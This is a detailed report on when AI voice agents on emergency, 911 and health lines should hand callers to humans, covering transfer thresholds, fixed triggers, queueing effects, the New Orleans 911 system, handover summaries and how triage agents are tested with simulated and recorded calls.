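The rule for sending an ambulance on a small chance of a heart attack also works for transfers. Let p be the chance that a caller comes to serious harm if the agent keeps the call, and L the cost of that harm. Let c be the cost of a transfer, which is mostly the call-taker's time and the longer wait for everyone else. Keeping the call has an expected cost of p × L. Transferring it costs c, assuming that the human then prevents the harm. The agent should therefore transfer when

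p × L > c, or equivalently p > c ÷ L.

If a missed emergency is 500 times as bad as a transfer, then L = 500, c = 1 and the threshold is 0.2%, or one in 500. A caller with a one in 300 chance of having a heart attack should therefore go to a human, even though 299 out of 300 such callers would not have needed one.

Medicine has used this reasoning since Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor withholds treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold, treats if it is above the higher one, and orders a test if it is in between. Another question is the equivalent of a test on the phone. Asking a caller whether the tightness in his chest has spread to his arm takes a few seconds, so the agent should ask before deciding whether to transfer the call if the answer could move the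 risk across the threshold for a transfer.

The simple rule assumes that the human always prevents the harm. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) includes a treatment's effectiveness in the calculation. For calls, if a transfer prevents only a share r of the harm, the threshold becomes c ÷ (r × L). It rises from 0.2% to 0.25% if r is 80%, and to 1% if a long queue reduces r to 20%. In that last case, the caller is in as much danger as before, but a transfer no longer helps much, so the agent may have to send an ambulance itself.

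Nobody can measure L from data alone, because it depends on how people weigh a death against other callers' time. Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues (2018), in *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, asked 313 Dutch family doctors about acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks. Three-quarters would accept no more than 50 needless referrals for each real case. Doctors who applied a limit of 50 to each patient would be treating a missed case as about 50 times as bad as a needless referral. A hospital referral costs much more than a few minutes of a nurse's time, so a ratio of 500 for phone transfers is not obviously excessive.

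Most of the doctors also wanted to miss no more than 1% of cases with atypical symptoms. Harskamp and colleagues point out that clinical judgement alone can't meet both targets, since a miss rate below 1% would mean referring almost everyone. An emergency centre that sets separate limits on missed emergencies and on transfers could face the same conflict.

### Why confidence is a poor trigger on its own

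An agent's confidence is usually about whether its answer is right, but the rule depends on the chance of serious harm. If an agent is 99% confident in "rest at home" and the other 1% is a heart attack, the risk is five times the threshold. An agent that is only 60% sure which street a noisy party is on has no reason to interrupt a dispatcher, and can ask the caller to spell the name instead.

An estimate of danger is also hard to check when the threshold is so low. Even if none of 1,000 callers with an estimated risk of 0.1% has an emergency, their true risk could plausibly be 0.3%. An operator would need about 1,500 such calls with no emergencies to be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.2%.

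An emergency line may never find out about the mistakes its agent makes on calls it doesn't transfer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) models a system that learns whether an AI's answer was right only when it sends the question to an expert. If the AI happens to do well on the first few questions at some confidence level, the system may stop sending questions at that level to the expert and never discover that the early results were lucky. The paper's method avoids this by assuming the lowest plausible accuracy until enough expert answers have come in. An emergency line can also have staff review a random sample of the calls the agent kept and follow up on what happened to the callers.

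Even a well-tested risk estimate is unreliable if the agent misheard a critical word, so the agent also needs some fixed triggers that transfer the call whatever the estimated risk. The limits in this table are judgements that an operator should test.

| Trigger | Possible rule | Danger that the estimate could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Named danger sign | Transfer if the caller reports abnormal breathing, weakness on one side or heavy bleeding | The caller's harmless explanation makes the case look routine |
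| Request for a human | Transfer the first time the caller asks | The caller knows something that the questions don't cover |
| Repeated misunderstanding | Transfer after two failed attempts at the same question | The speech recogniser is confident in the wrong words |
| Silence | Ask once if the caller is there, then transfer with the line open | The caller has collapsed or can't safely speak |

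*KinyaMed* (2026) describes a medical triage system with a similar safeguard. A layer of fixed rules runs before the AI model, and certain terms force a case into the critical category. The rules can only raise a case's urgency, and the database rejects any record in which they have lowered it. Cases that the model can't classify rank below critical cases but above urgent ones. According to the paper, the rules layer currently changes nothing, so the paper offers a design to copy but no evidence that the rules catch emergencies.

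Fixed triggers also cause false alarms. A program that looks only for the words "chest pain" will react to "no chest pain", and one that tries to handle negation can miss a real emergency if the speech recogniser wrongly inserts a "no". When the wording is unclear, the agent can ask one direct question and transfer the call unless the answer clearly rules out the danger.

### Why most transfers will be needless

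Suppose a line receives 10,000 calls and 1% are emergencies. The agent transfers 95% of the emergencies (its sensitivity) and keeps 90% of the other calls (its specificity).

| | Transferred | Kept by the agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Not an emergency | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,085 | 8,915 | 10,000 |

Only about 9% of the transferred calls are emergencies, because emergencies are rare among all calls. Most warnings from suicide-prediction software are false alarms for the same reason: suicide is rare. A call-taker who finds that most transferred calls aren't emergencies may start to expect that the next one isn't either.

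This agent is still doing well by the threshold rule. With L = 500 and c = 1, its 1,085 transfers and five misses give a total loss of 3,585, compared with 10,000 for transferring every call and 50,000 for transferring none.

If the operator makes the agent more cautious, it might catch 98 emergencies but needlessly transfer 1,980 callers. That is 993 more needless transfers for three more emergencies caught, or 331 for each. The change is worthwhile if missing an emergency is as bad as 500 needless transfers. But if each needless transfer does twice as much harm on a busy evening, a miss is only as bad as 250 of them, and the original setting is better.

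### How transfers lengthen the queue

The wait for a transfer can rise much faster than the number of calls. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, analyses transfers to humans with Erlang C, a standard formula for the chance that someone has to queue. The average wait is P ÷ (sμ − λ), where P is that chance, s is the number of call-takers, μ is the number of calls each can finish per hour and λ is the number of calls that arrive per hour.

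For an imaginary centre with five call-takers who spend an average of five minutes on each call, the formula gives these waits:

| Calls per hour | Share of time call-takers are busy | Chance of waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 70% | 38% | 1 min 16 s |
| 48 | 80% | 55% | 2 min 46 s |
| 54 | 90% | 76% | 7 min 37 s |
| 57 | 95% | 88% | 17 min 33 s |

If the agent adds 12 needless transfers an hour to the original 42 calls, the average wait becomes six times as long. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which delays are modest until staff are busy about 80% of the time and then rise sharply. At 60 calls an hour, this centre would have no spare capacity and the queue would keep growing.

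These figures assume that nobody hangs up. Some queueing models allow for hang-ups but assume that those callers never ring back. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), which studies phone lines for SNAP, the American food-aid programme, found that this assumption can badly underestimate the staff a line needs, because many people do ring back and lengthen the queue later. In some cases the standard model's staffing estimate was 84% lower than that of a model that included redials. People in an emergency may redial even sooner than SNAP callers.

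One response is to change the threshold for transferring a call as the queue changes. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, prove that in their model the best threshold rises as the queue grows and falls as the AI becomes less reliable. They also find that with enough calls and an unreliable enough AI, no threshold can both keep the system safe and stop the queue from growing indefinitely.

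Because their model counts all costs as money, a caller to an emergency line with a 1 in 400 chance of serious harm would reach a human on a quiet morning but not on a busy Saturday night. This result is uncomfortable, and it seems better to raise the transfer threshold only for calls with no danger signs and to answer the riskiest callers first. The fixed triggers should apply however long the queue is.

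Putting high-risk callers first works only if the agent doesn't flag too many people. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) modelled software that moves brain scans up a radiologist's queue when it flags them as showing a possible blocked artery. As false alarms increased, patients with blocked arteries gained less time, and the delay for patients with bleeding around the brain grew to about 50 minutes. A voice agent that flags every anxious caller could similarly delay a quieter caller who is having a stroke.

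### When an AI helps or harms a crisis line

*When AI Listens First* (February 2026) applies queueing theory to mental health helplines. In its model, every caller first talks to a generative AI, which may transfer them to a human counsellor. The AI identifies risk and offers emotional support. Callers may hang up while they wait.

In this model, improving the AI's triage or conversation can leave the helpline's outcomes unchanged or make them worse, because it affects how long callers wait and whether they hang up.

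For example, suppose counsellors can take 20 callers an hour, and the AI transfers 20, ten of whom are in serious danger. The operator then makes the AI warmer, so ten more low-risk callers stay on the line and ask for a counsellor. If counsellors take the 30 callers in order of arrival, only about seven of the ten in danger get through, and the line is less safe than before. But if the warmer conversation gives low-risk callers all the help they wanted, fewer of them join the queue and the people in danger reach a counsellor sooner.

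The AI helps if it frees more of the counsellors' time than it uses, and if the callers who most need a counsellor don't hang up before reaching one. A helpline would have to measure both before launching it.

The model also implies that, under mild conditions, developers should put all their effort into either triage or emotional support, depending on which is more effective and how much each helps the other. The rules of a real line may not allow that choice. For example, an agent for 988 would have to ask every caller about suicide, so it could hardly specialise in support alone.

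### How the New Orleans 911 system works

New Orleans has used AI on some 911 calls since autumn 2023. The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs the city's 911 centre, published an account of the system in August 2026 after news stories wrongly claimed that AI was replacing its staff. According to OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), it works like this:

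1. Someone reports a car crash, and the centre notifies responders.
2. Another 911 call comes in from within 200 metres of that crash. The AI answers only if every operator is busy.
3. The AI says that the caller has reached New Orleans 911 and asks if they are calling about the accident at that location.
4. If the caller gives any answer except "yes", in any language, the call returns to the queue for a human.
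5. If the caller says "yes", the AI explains that 911 knows about the accident. It asks the caller to stay on the line if they were involved or have more information, and says that otherwise they may hang up.

The AI is not a large language model. According to Fox News, it can't end a call, send responders or decide how urgent a call is, and it returns callers it can't understand to a human.

The design avoids most of the problems with confidence because the AI never has to estimate how much danger the caller is in. It asks one question that the caller can usually answer, and it transfers the call to a human by default. A caller with a different emergency loses only a few seconds, because all the operators were already busy.

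In Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*, OPCD's director, Karl Fasold, estimated that the system also saves call-takers at least two hours a day, at a centre about 40% short of full staffing. He said in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that each crash brings 20 or more calls. Carbyne, which makes the system, says that distressed callers got an answer up to 40 seconds faster on average.

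### Which callers it could still fail

The riskiest answer is a mistaken "yes". A driver who sees a second crash 100 metres from the first may assume the AI means the one in front of her. Another caller may correctly confirm the location without realising he has new information, such as that a passenger has stopped breathing since the first call. The AI invites callers with more information to stay on the line, but he may assume 911 already knows.

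Callers may also say "yes, but", as many did in the Perth cardiac arrest calls. If the New Orleans system processes only the first word, it could miss "yes, but the car's on fire". Accents could also cause errors (Tyler, 2026, *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*), although OPCD trained the system on local 911 recordings.

A mistaken "yes" is hard to correct. The centre normally calls back people who hang up before reaching an operator, but Fasold told Audacy that it doesn't need to call back those who confirm the crash and then hang up. Their details stay in the call log, but nobody has a reason to check them.

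The most serious known misclassification came during the Bourbon Street terrorist attack, in which a man drove a truck into a crowd. Government Technology reports that the AI answered the first two 911 calls before routing them to a human, and that the centre classed the attack as a hit-and-run for about 20 seconds. It is unclear how those calls met the condition that someone had already reported a crash. The safeguard worked in that both callers reached a human, but the published accounts don't show whether the misclassification delayed help.

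OPCD says it reviewed every call the system handled in its first three months and found no errors. That is encouraging but doesn't rule out rare errors. If the review covered about 3,500 calls, finding none would still be consistent with an error rate of up to roughly one in 1,200. Reviewers also can't tell from a recording of someone saying "yes" and hanging up what that person failed to mention.

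Fasold doesn't plan to let AI handle real emergencies on 911. He is more relaxed about 311, the city's information line, where he says a mistake is "not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience", according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026). His reasoning matches the threshold rule, with a small L for 311. But L is small only for calls that belong on 311, so a 311 agent still needs triggers for transferring a caller who dials it by mistake in an emergency.

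### What the human needs to know

Information often goes missing when one person hands a patient to another. *Usage of documented pre-hospital observations in secondary care* followed 501 patients whose ambulance crews reported to a dispatch centre by radio or phone. Of the selected details in the crews' records, 53% also appeared in the centre's. Most of the centre's records included how the injury happened and which drugs the crew had given, but fewer than a third of the details about fluids or immobilisation were recorded there. Dispatchers may have heard some of the missing details but not written them down.

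*Prospective Observational Multisite Study of Handover in the Emergency Department* covered 721 handovers at three hospitals. The handovers lasted 71 seconds on average. The person handing over gave a suspected diagnosis in 96% of cases, but gave the patient's age in 47% and the time of the emergency in 38%. Staff asked further questions in about three-quarters of the handovers.

These were handovers between people, and software won't forget the caller's age. But it could easily copy the habit of passing on the conclusion without the facts behind it. "Probable muscle strain" would be a dangerous summary of the call from the 58-year-old man with a tight chest. A better one would be:

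"The patient is a 58-year-old man at home. He has had chest tightness since dinner and thinks he pulled a muscle moving boxes. He may be sweating. I'm not sure if he said the tightness began fifteen or fifty minutes ago. I haven't asked about past heart trouble. An ambulance is on its way."

This takes about 20 seconds to say. It separates what the caller reported from what he thinks is wrong, and the nurse learns what the agent has already done and which two questions to ask first. The full transcript can go on her screen with the recording of the doubtful word, so she can check the word without asking the caller to start again.

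### Will staff trust the summary too much?

There is little direct evidence on whether call-takers defer to an AI's summary. The closest comes from *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026), which studied an AI assistant for counsellors at a text-based crisis service in India and found near-universal acceptance among clinicians. That could mean the assistant was good, the counsellors didn't check it closely, or both.

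Long queues give staff a reason to check less. *Queue & AI* (2026), another queueing model, notes that time spent reviewing an AI's work competes with every other task waiting for a human. It also shows that AI can reduce the average time people spend on each task but make the overall wait longer, partly because some mistakes pass review and cause more work later. For example, a nurse who accepts a wrong summary may save a minute, but the caller may get sicker and have to call again.

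Staff can also ignore what is on the screen, as Copenhagen's call-takers did with the worry ratings. To guard against both problems, the summary should be short and put the caller's own words before any suggested disposition. The call-taker should then ask again about the one or two most important facts. In a suspected cardiac arrest, she should instead carry on with CPR instructions and check the breathing only if something suggests the patient is recovering.

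### Making the transfer

In a warm transfer, the agent stays on the line and briefs the human while the caller listens, so the caller can correct errors such as a wrong number of minutes. The agent should leave only after the human has spoken to the caller.

The agent should send its summary to the call-taker's screen when a spoken briefing would be unsuitable. Someone in a suicidal crisis may hate hearing a machine describe them to a stranger, and someone hiding from a violent partner may not be safe if the phone makes any noise.

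Before the transfer, the agent should tell the caller what is happening and what to do in the meantime: "I'm getting you a nurse now. Please stay on the line. If we get cut off, she'll ring you back on this number." The agent should promise a return call only if the centre makes them.

Calls sometimes drop, so the agent should confirm the location and phone number early in an urgent call. If that happens, the caller should keep their place in the queue, and calling again from the same number should bring up the existing record. New Orleans does part of this by calling back people who hang up after joining the queue for a human. On a crisis line, the agent should first ask whether it is safe to call back, because someone else might answer.

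### When nobody is free

A transfer is useless if the human arrives too late. *SARC* compares the expected wait with the time in which someone can still undo an action without added cost. If the wait is longer, the operator must add staff, transfer fewer cases or block the action. *SARC* also requires the system to treat the action as denied by default when nobody can respond in time.

That default suits an AI agent asking permission to make a payment, but on an emergency line, doing nothing can kill the caller. Denying "stay at home" is safe enough. Denying an ambulance is not. Each type of call therefore needs its own default:

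- **Suspected cardiac arrest:** send a crew and start CPR instructions at once. Even the 76-second average wait in the quietest version of the imaginary centre is too long.
- **Possible heart attack or stroke:** send an ambulance, then keep trying to reach a human.
- **Unclear symptoms on a health line:** give the more urgent of the plausible dispositions, with a warning sign and a time to ring back.
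- **Possible suicide risk:** stay on the line, keep asking directly about safety and try a backup centre. If the caller's life is in immediate danger, alert emergency services under the line's own policy.
- **Noise complaint:** take the details and arrange a call back.

An agent that can't send an ambulance or give CPR instructions can't carry out the first two defaults. An operator may have good reason to withhold those powers, but then needs to keep a call-taker free for transferred calls or put those calls at the front of the queue.

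The agent should also be honest about the wait. If it says "Nobody is free yet, but the ambulance is already coming and I'm staying on the line," the caller has a reason not to hang up and redial. If it says "Someone will be with you shortly," a man with chest pain could keep waiting when he should be unlocking the front door for the ambulance crew.

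## Testing with simulated and recorded calls

Simulated and recorded calls let an operator measure how often its agent misses emergencies without putting anyone at risk, whereas each miss on a live line would leave a caller without the help they needed. They can also supply emergencies much faster than a live line.

A test needs many emergencies to show that an agent rarely misses one, even if the agent misses none during the test. If an agent misses a share p of emergencies, its chance of handling n in a row without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n emergencies and no misses, the operator can therefore be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 3 ÷ n.

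To show a miss rate below 1%, the agent has to get about 300 emergencies right in a row. If 1% of a line's calls are emergencies, reaching 300 takes about 30,000 ordinary calls, and an agent whose true miss rate was 5% would fail about 15 callers in that time. A single miss raises the requirement to about 475 emergencies.

The rule assumes that the test emergencies are separate cases of the kinds the line receives. Running one stroke case 300 times mostly shows that the agent recognises that case.

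### What existing tests have found

Most published tests use typed conversations. *MATRIX* (Lim, He and colleagues, 2025) used one language model to play patients and another to judge how the agent treated them. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, 2026) compared an assistant's advice with the judgement of a panel of physicians. *Evaluating the Safety of Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Triage Systems* (Margolis, Schriger and Ioannides) tested six products on the same 60 cases, a set called TriageBench. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on written cases.

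The exception is *Evaluating a Medical-Grade Voice AI for Patient and Caregiver Guidance*, in which nearly 1,000 American nurses played patients and carers in more than 20,000 spoken conversations with a voice agent.

| Test | Who played the caller | Medium | System tested | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | Language model | Text | Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mostly staff of Ufonia, which makes a clinical voice agent |
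| Patwardhan | Language model | Text | Verily's assistant, built on GPT-5.4-mini | Verily |
| Margolis and colleagues | Simulated patient | Text | Six products, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Doctronic | A UCLA medical school project |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Nobody: one written message per case | Text | ChatGPT Health | Mount Sinai, independently of OpenAI |
| *Evaluating a Medical-Grade Voice AI* | Nurses | Speech | Synthio Labs' voice agent | Synthio Labs |

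Lim's team first listed 17 types of patient behaviour, 28 things the agent should do and 40 ways it could fail. Across 2,100 conversations, the models correctly handled only 18% of emergencies related to the condition they were asking about (30% for the best models) and 33% of unrelated ones. All five models are now old and were taking medical histories, so the figures are a poor guide to how a current triage agent would perform. The method is still useful because it deliberately creates situations that an operator might wait months to see.

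A test of that size depends on the accuracy of its automated judge. On 240 conversations that clinicians had also labelled, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 99.9% of those with a planted hazard, while the clinicians caught 95%. Both wrongly failed 16% of the safe conversations, an error rate too low to explain the poor results on emergencies. But a language model had written the hazards into the transcripts, and another model may spot them more easily than the failings of a real call.

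Agreement was much weaker in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026), where GPT-5.2 scored triage advice from two tools on a scale of 1 to 6. Its scores had an average correlation of only about 0.19 with clinicians' scores. The clinicians gave one of the tools near-perfect scores, which left little variation for GPT-5.2 to match. Scoring advice was also harder than spotting a named hazard. An operator could reasonably use an automated judge to search thousands of calls for specific failures, with clinicians checking a sample, but shouldn't rely on its quality scores.

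Verily's test came closest to a pass-or-fail exam. The company fixed the version of its assistant and set the pass marks in advance. Five physicians were assigned to each of 772 invented cases and chose a level of care without seeing the assistant's advice. The assistant could pass only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval fell below the limit.

| Error | Cases | Rate (95% interval) | Limit | Result |
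|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertriage of urgent cases | 28 of 406 | 6.9% (4.6% to 9.8%) | 5% | Failed |
| Undertriage of non-urgent cases needing a clinician | 56 of 305 | 18.4% (14.2% to 23.2%) | 15% | Failed |
| Overtriage | 40 of 364 | 11.0% (8.0% to 14.7%) | 30% | Passed |

To pass, the assistant could miss only about 11 of the 406 urgent cases. It missed 28, mostly in cases that divided the physicians. It missed 3 of the 312 cases that all five physicians agreed were urgent (1%) and 25 of the other 94 (27%). Some of those 25 may be defensible judgements, but callers with unclear symptoms are also the ones who most need good triage. The assistant had each patient's medical history, including a recent visit to a doctor, which a phone line often lacks. All the authors worked for Verily and held shares in it, so the two failures they published make the results more believable.

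None of the six products in TriageBench undertriaged any of its 20 emergencies. By the 3 ÷ n rule, each could still be missing up to about 15% of such cases. The results can't be pooled as 120 emergencies, because they come from different systems tested on the same 20 cases. The errors occurred in 20 less urgent cases, which needed a clinician but not an emergency department. Doctronic, a commercial triage tool, advised care at home in four of them and Claude Opus 4.7 in three.

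Like an average calibration score, an overall miss rate can hide a weakness on one type of complaint. In a separate analysis of 10,030 emergency department records, Heerschap and colleagues tested two tools. The better one undertriaged 13% of all cases but 26% of those with acute neurological complaints. An operator that wants to show a miss rate below 1% for strokes therefore needs about 300 stroke calls, and heart attack calls don't count toward that total.

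### What the spoken tests add

The nurses in the Synthio study gave the agent top ratings more than 97% of the time for accuracy, empathy, clarity, appropriate advice and keeping to the evidence. They found small faults in its pacing and in how it ended calls, which a typed test would not have revealed. But the agent was built for patient-support programmes run by drug companies, and the 30 scenarios covered conditions such as diabetes and cancer, not emergency triage. The ratings also don't provide a miss rate, and a nurse playing a patient probably describes symptoms more clearly than a frightened parent would. Sridhar (2025), Synthio's chief operating officer, published the results on the company's own website in *Evaluating Our Voice AI with a Nurse Panel Study*.

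Hippocratic AI reports that its agent detected 99.75% of the cases it should pass to a human, based on 3,400 call transcripts that nurses had labelled. A transcript test can't count emergencies that the agent would have misheard. The company's own *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) puts the error rate at 7.3% for medical speech recognition and 0.07% for escalation. It describes more than 500,000 test calls by over 7,000 clinicians, and argues that live audio exposes failures that curated data miss. Even an operator that doubts the vendor's figures therefore has good reason to test the whole system by phone.

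### How the scoring can change the result

The Mount Sinai study became known for finding that ChatGPT Health undertriaged 52% of emergencies. That figure comes from 33 of 64 answers about two illnesses, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. The tool did not undertriage in any of its 128 answers about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. But those answers were variations on four illnesses, so applying the 3 ÷ n rule with n = 128 would make the tool look safer than the test can show.

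Each prompt contained the whole case and included instructions to ask no questions and to answer with one of four letters, which stood for recommendations from "monitor at home" to "go to the ER now". OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British doctors, that this didn't reflect how people typically use the product.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six other models on the same cases. With the original format, the models undertriaged 17% of the emergencies. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer in prose, the rate was 50%. When they kept the patient's words but asked for a single-letter answer, the rate was 21%.

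All the prose answers that counted as misses told the patient to see a doctor soon, usually the same day. Many added a condition, such as going to the emergency department if a home blood test was high. The judges had to reduce each answer to one letter, and they chose the letter for "within 24 to 48 hours". The models wrote new answers for each format, so some of the difference between formats may reflect a real change in their advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend tests with prepared answers to the model's questions, so that the model can finish its assessment before anyone scores it.

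A voice agent creates the same problem, because its advice is also prose. Its records may list "emergency department" when the caller heard "get seen today", so the operator can't rely on the records alone. Callers to nurse lines have sometimes reported a different disposition from the one the nurse gave. A test should therefore record both the agent's disposition and what a listener thinks the agent told the caller to do.

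Testing should also record the agent's confidence, to see whether it falls when the agent is wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they undertriaged an emergency. *ELICITED* (2026), a test in which models question a simulated patient, found that some models make severe undertriage errors without any drop in confidence. But GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence on such errors, so the problem may be easing in newer models.

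### Replaying recorded calls

An emergency centre's recorded calls contain real fear, accents and background noise, and the centre can often find out what happened to the patient. Instead of waiting for 30,000 new calls, it can search its archive for 300 confirmed emergencies, play the caller's side to the agent and check whether the agent notices the danger. Selecting calls by outcome works for measuring the miss rate, but it would distort a test of calibration.

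A recorded caller can't answer a new question. If the agent asks about the patient's breathing and the original call-taker had asked about his age, the recording continues with "fifty-eight". Recordings are therefore best for testing short stretches of a call. An operator could play the agent hundreds of versions of "yes, but he's gasping" and count how often it asks again, treats the patient as in cardiac arrest, or records a yes. The operator could also stop each recording when a caller mentions a danger sign and check whether the agent would transfer the call.

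Call archives have gaps too, with few recordings of people who hung up before speaking, and access to the archives requires strict privacy protection. Because a recording can't respond to the agent, the operator needs a caller who can in order to test how the agent handles a whole conversation.

### Simulated 911 callers

*DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to play a caller and a dispatcher, who talk to each other in text. It covers 32 types of complaint and six types of caller, including a bystander, several people giving conflicting accounts, and someone who speaks little of the dispatcher's language. The cases are built from hospital records, and the manner of speaking is based on five real 911 transcripts. Four physicians reviewed 100 simulated calls and found that the dispatcher contacted the correct additional services in 94% and gave advice in 91%.

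Those results may overstate the dispatcher's performance, because both models draw on the same medical knowledge base. The simulated caller may describe a heart attack in the terms used in the dispatcher's protocol, whereas a real caller might say "he's gone a funny colour". Li and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation doesn't reproduce background noise or extreme emotion. Chinese public research funds and a Hong Kong university paid for the work.

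*Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes a system that Nashville's emergency centre uses to train staff. Trainees speak with simulated callers on the same kind of phone equipment they use for live calls. The callers have 100 combinations of age, emotion, language ability and vulnerability, and the calls include background sounds. In six months, 190 people completed 1,120 sessions. The US National Science Foundation, the Department of Education and a Google research award supported the project.

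After the centre's staff tried an early version, the researchers realised that the variety of callers mattered more than the extra types of incident they had expected to need. A heart attack reported by a calm native speaker takes different skills to handle from one reported by someone panicking in a second language. Trainers brought clips of real calls and asked whether the system could reproduce a particular kind of distress.

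An operator could test a voice agent by having it take a trainee's place in simulated calls. The Nashville system already checks 1,651 protocol requirements, such as asking for the address within the first three turns. On 1,244 real calls, its checks agreed with experts about 94% to 96% of the time, compared with 88% for the best method that used only a language model. But an agent can meet every requirement and still sound confident when its advice is bad.

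The simulated callers would also need to be harder to deal with. The most informative method is to run the same case twice, changing one thing, so that any difference in the disposition has a clear cause:

- Noise: add a television, traffic or a crying child at a measured volume, then send the sound through a real mobile connection.
- Accents: use recordings of people who have the accent, since a synthetic imitation may be easier for software to recognise.
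- Interruptions: have the caller speak over the agent halfway through an instruction, and check that the agent stops, listens and then gives the whole instruction again.
- Panic: have the caller shout, repeat the address, fail to answer or leave the phone, using actors if the synthetic voice sounds too orderly.
- Playing symptoms down: have the caller offer a harmless explanation, answer "not really" and reveal the worst symptom only if the agent asks directly.

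The Mount Sinai study included a simple version of the last test. For cases on the border between two levels of urgency, adding a remark that minimised the symptoms raised the share of shifted answers from 3.3% to 13.3%. The remark had no clear effect on unambiguous cases, so a test bank of only textbook emergencies would miss this weakness.

Testers may leave out the most difficult callers, even though an emergency line can't exclude them. *Voice AI Supports Pre-Procedural Cardiac Calls* describes a live agent that phoned heart patients before a procedure. The evaluation included only English speakers who could take the call without an interpreter, relative or carer.

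### The missing test: how serious the caller thinks it is

An agent could pass all of these tests and still leave callers too calm. None of them measures heard confidence by asking people who have listened to the agent how likely serious illness is, then comparing their answers with what happened to similar patients. Such a test needs only volunteers and could work like this:

1. Choose a type of call for which the line knows the outcomes, such as adults with stomach pain who gave similar answers about fever, vomiting and when the pain began. Use hospital records to find out how many needed hospital treatment within two days.
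2. Run the agent on calls with those answers and keep its actual audio, as it sounds over a phone.
3. Play each recording once to people who have not heard the agent before, and ask them to imagine being the caller. Then ask, "Out of 100 people with these symptoms, how many will need hospital treatment within two days?" and "What would you do now?"
4. Subtract the listeners' average estimate from the true rate.

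A hypothetical agent says, "This is probably a stomach bug, so see your doctor in the morning." Listeners estimate that 5% of callers who are told this will need hospital treatment, but the true rate is 12%, a gap of 7 percentage points of false reassurance. If they had estimated 20%, the gap would have been 8 points of needless alarm. Expected calibration error would not reveal either problem, because it is calculated from the agent's confidence, not the listeners' estimates.

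The 7-point gap would be uncertain. A rate of 12% estimated from 1,000 past calls could be off by about 2 points either way. If listeners' estimates had a standard deviation of 15 points, the average from 220 listeners could also be off by about 2 points. The real gap would then probably be between 4 and 10 points.

People are also bad at estimating medical risks, as were the patients who read that a side effect was "common". Another group should therefore hear only the caller's side. If they estimate 15%, the agent's reply has lowered the estimate by 10 points. If they also estimate 5%, listeners were already underestimating the risk and the agent failed to correct them. The agent might then need to give a clearer warning rather than sound less certain.

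The results should include the spread of listeners' estimates as well as the average, because an average of 5% could mean that everyone said 5%, or that half said zero and half said 10%. It matters even more what listeners would do. If nearly all would see a doctor in the morning, their low estimate does less harm, though it could stop them from ringing back if the pain gets worse overnight.

### Separating the words from the voice

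To find the cause of false reassurance, the operator should vary the wording and the prosody separately. In the same invented example, four groups might give these average estimates, against a true rate of 12%:

| Wording | Steady voice | Less certain voice |
|---|---|---|
| "This is a stomach bug" | 3% | 6% |
| "This is probably a stomach bug" | 5% | 11% |

"Probably" raises the estimate by only 2 points in the steady voice but by 5 in the less certain voice, where the false reassurance almost disappears. An operator that had tested only the wording might have concluded that hedges don't work. Having a fifth group read the sentence would show whether the agent's usual voice takes away doubt that the text conveys.

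The instruction should be compared separately, because a less certain voice could also make "see your doctor in the morning" sound optional. The best version would bring the estimate close to 12% without reducing the share of people who would see their doctor. The operator should set limits for both measures before seeing the results, as Verily did for triage errors.

Clinicians shouldn't stand in for listeners when test calls are rated. When Heerschap and colleagues had clinicians and non-clinicians rate the same triage conversations, the two groups' scores were almost unrelated. The non-clinicians rated one tool almost a point lower for trust on the six-point scale than the clinicians did. There were only two non-clinicians, so this is a reason for caution rather than a reliable estimate of the difference, but asking the public takes little effort.

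The listeners should include second-language speakers and older people, some of them with hearing loss. These groups may miss a quiet "probably" or take it to mean something stronger, so the operator should report each group's results separately. Some listeners should do the test under stress, for example against a clock while a recording of a crying baby plays. This would show whether they still notice a hedge when their attention is divided, but it wouldn't reproduce the fear for someone's life that a real caller may feel.

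### Can a simulated caller replace a frightened one?

Simulated callers can look convincing. Lim and colleagues showed 13 members of the public four pairs of transcripts, each with one real and one simulated consultation. In three of the four pairs, most people thought the simulated one was more realistic. But these were written conversations about bone health, and the participants disagreed about what a realistic patient sounds like. Some expected short answers, while others thought a normal person would be less precise.

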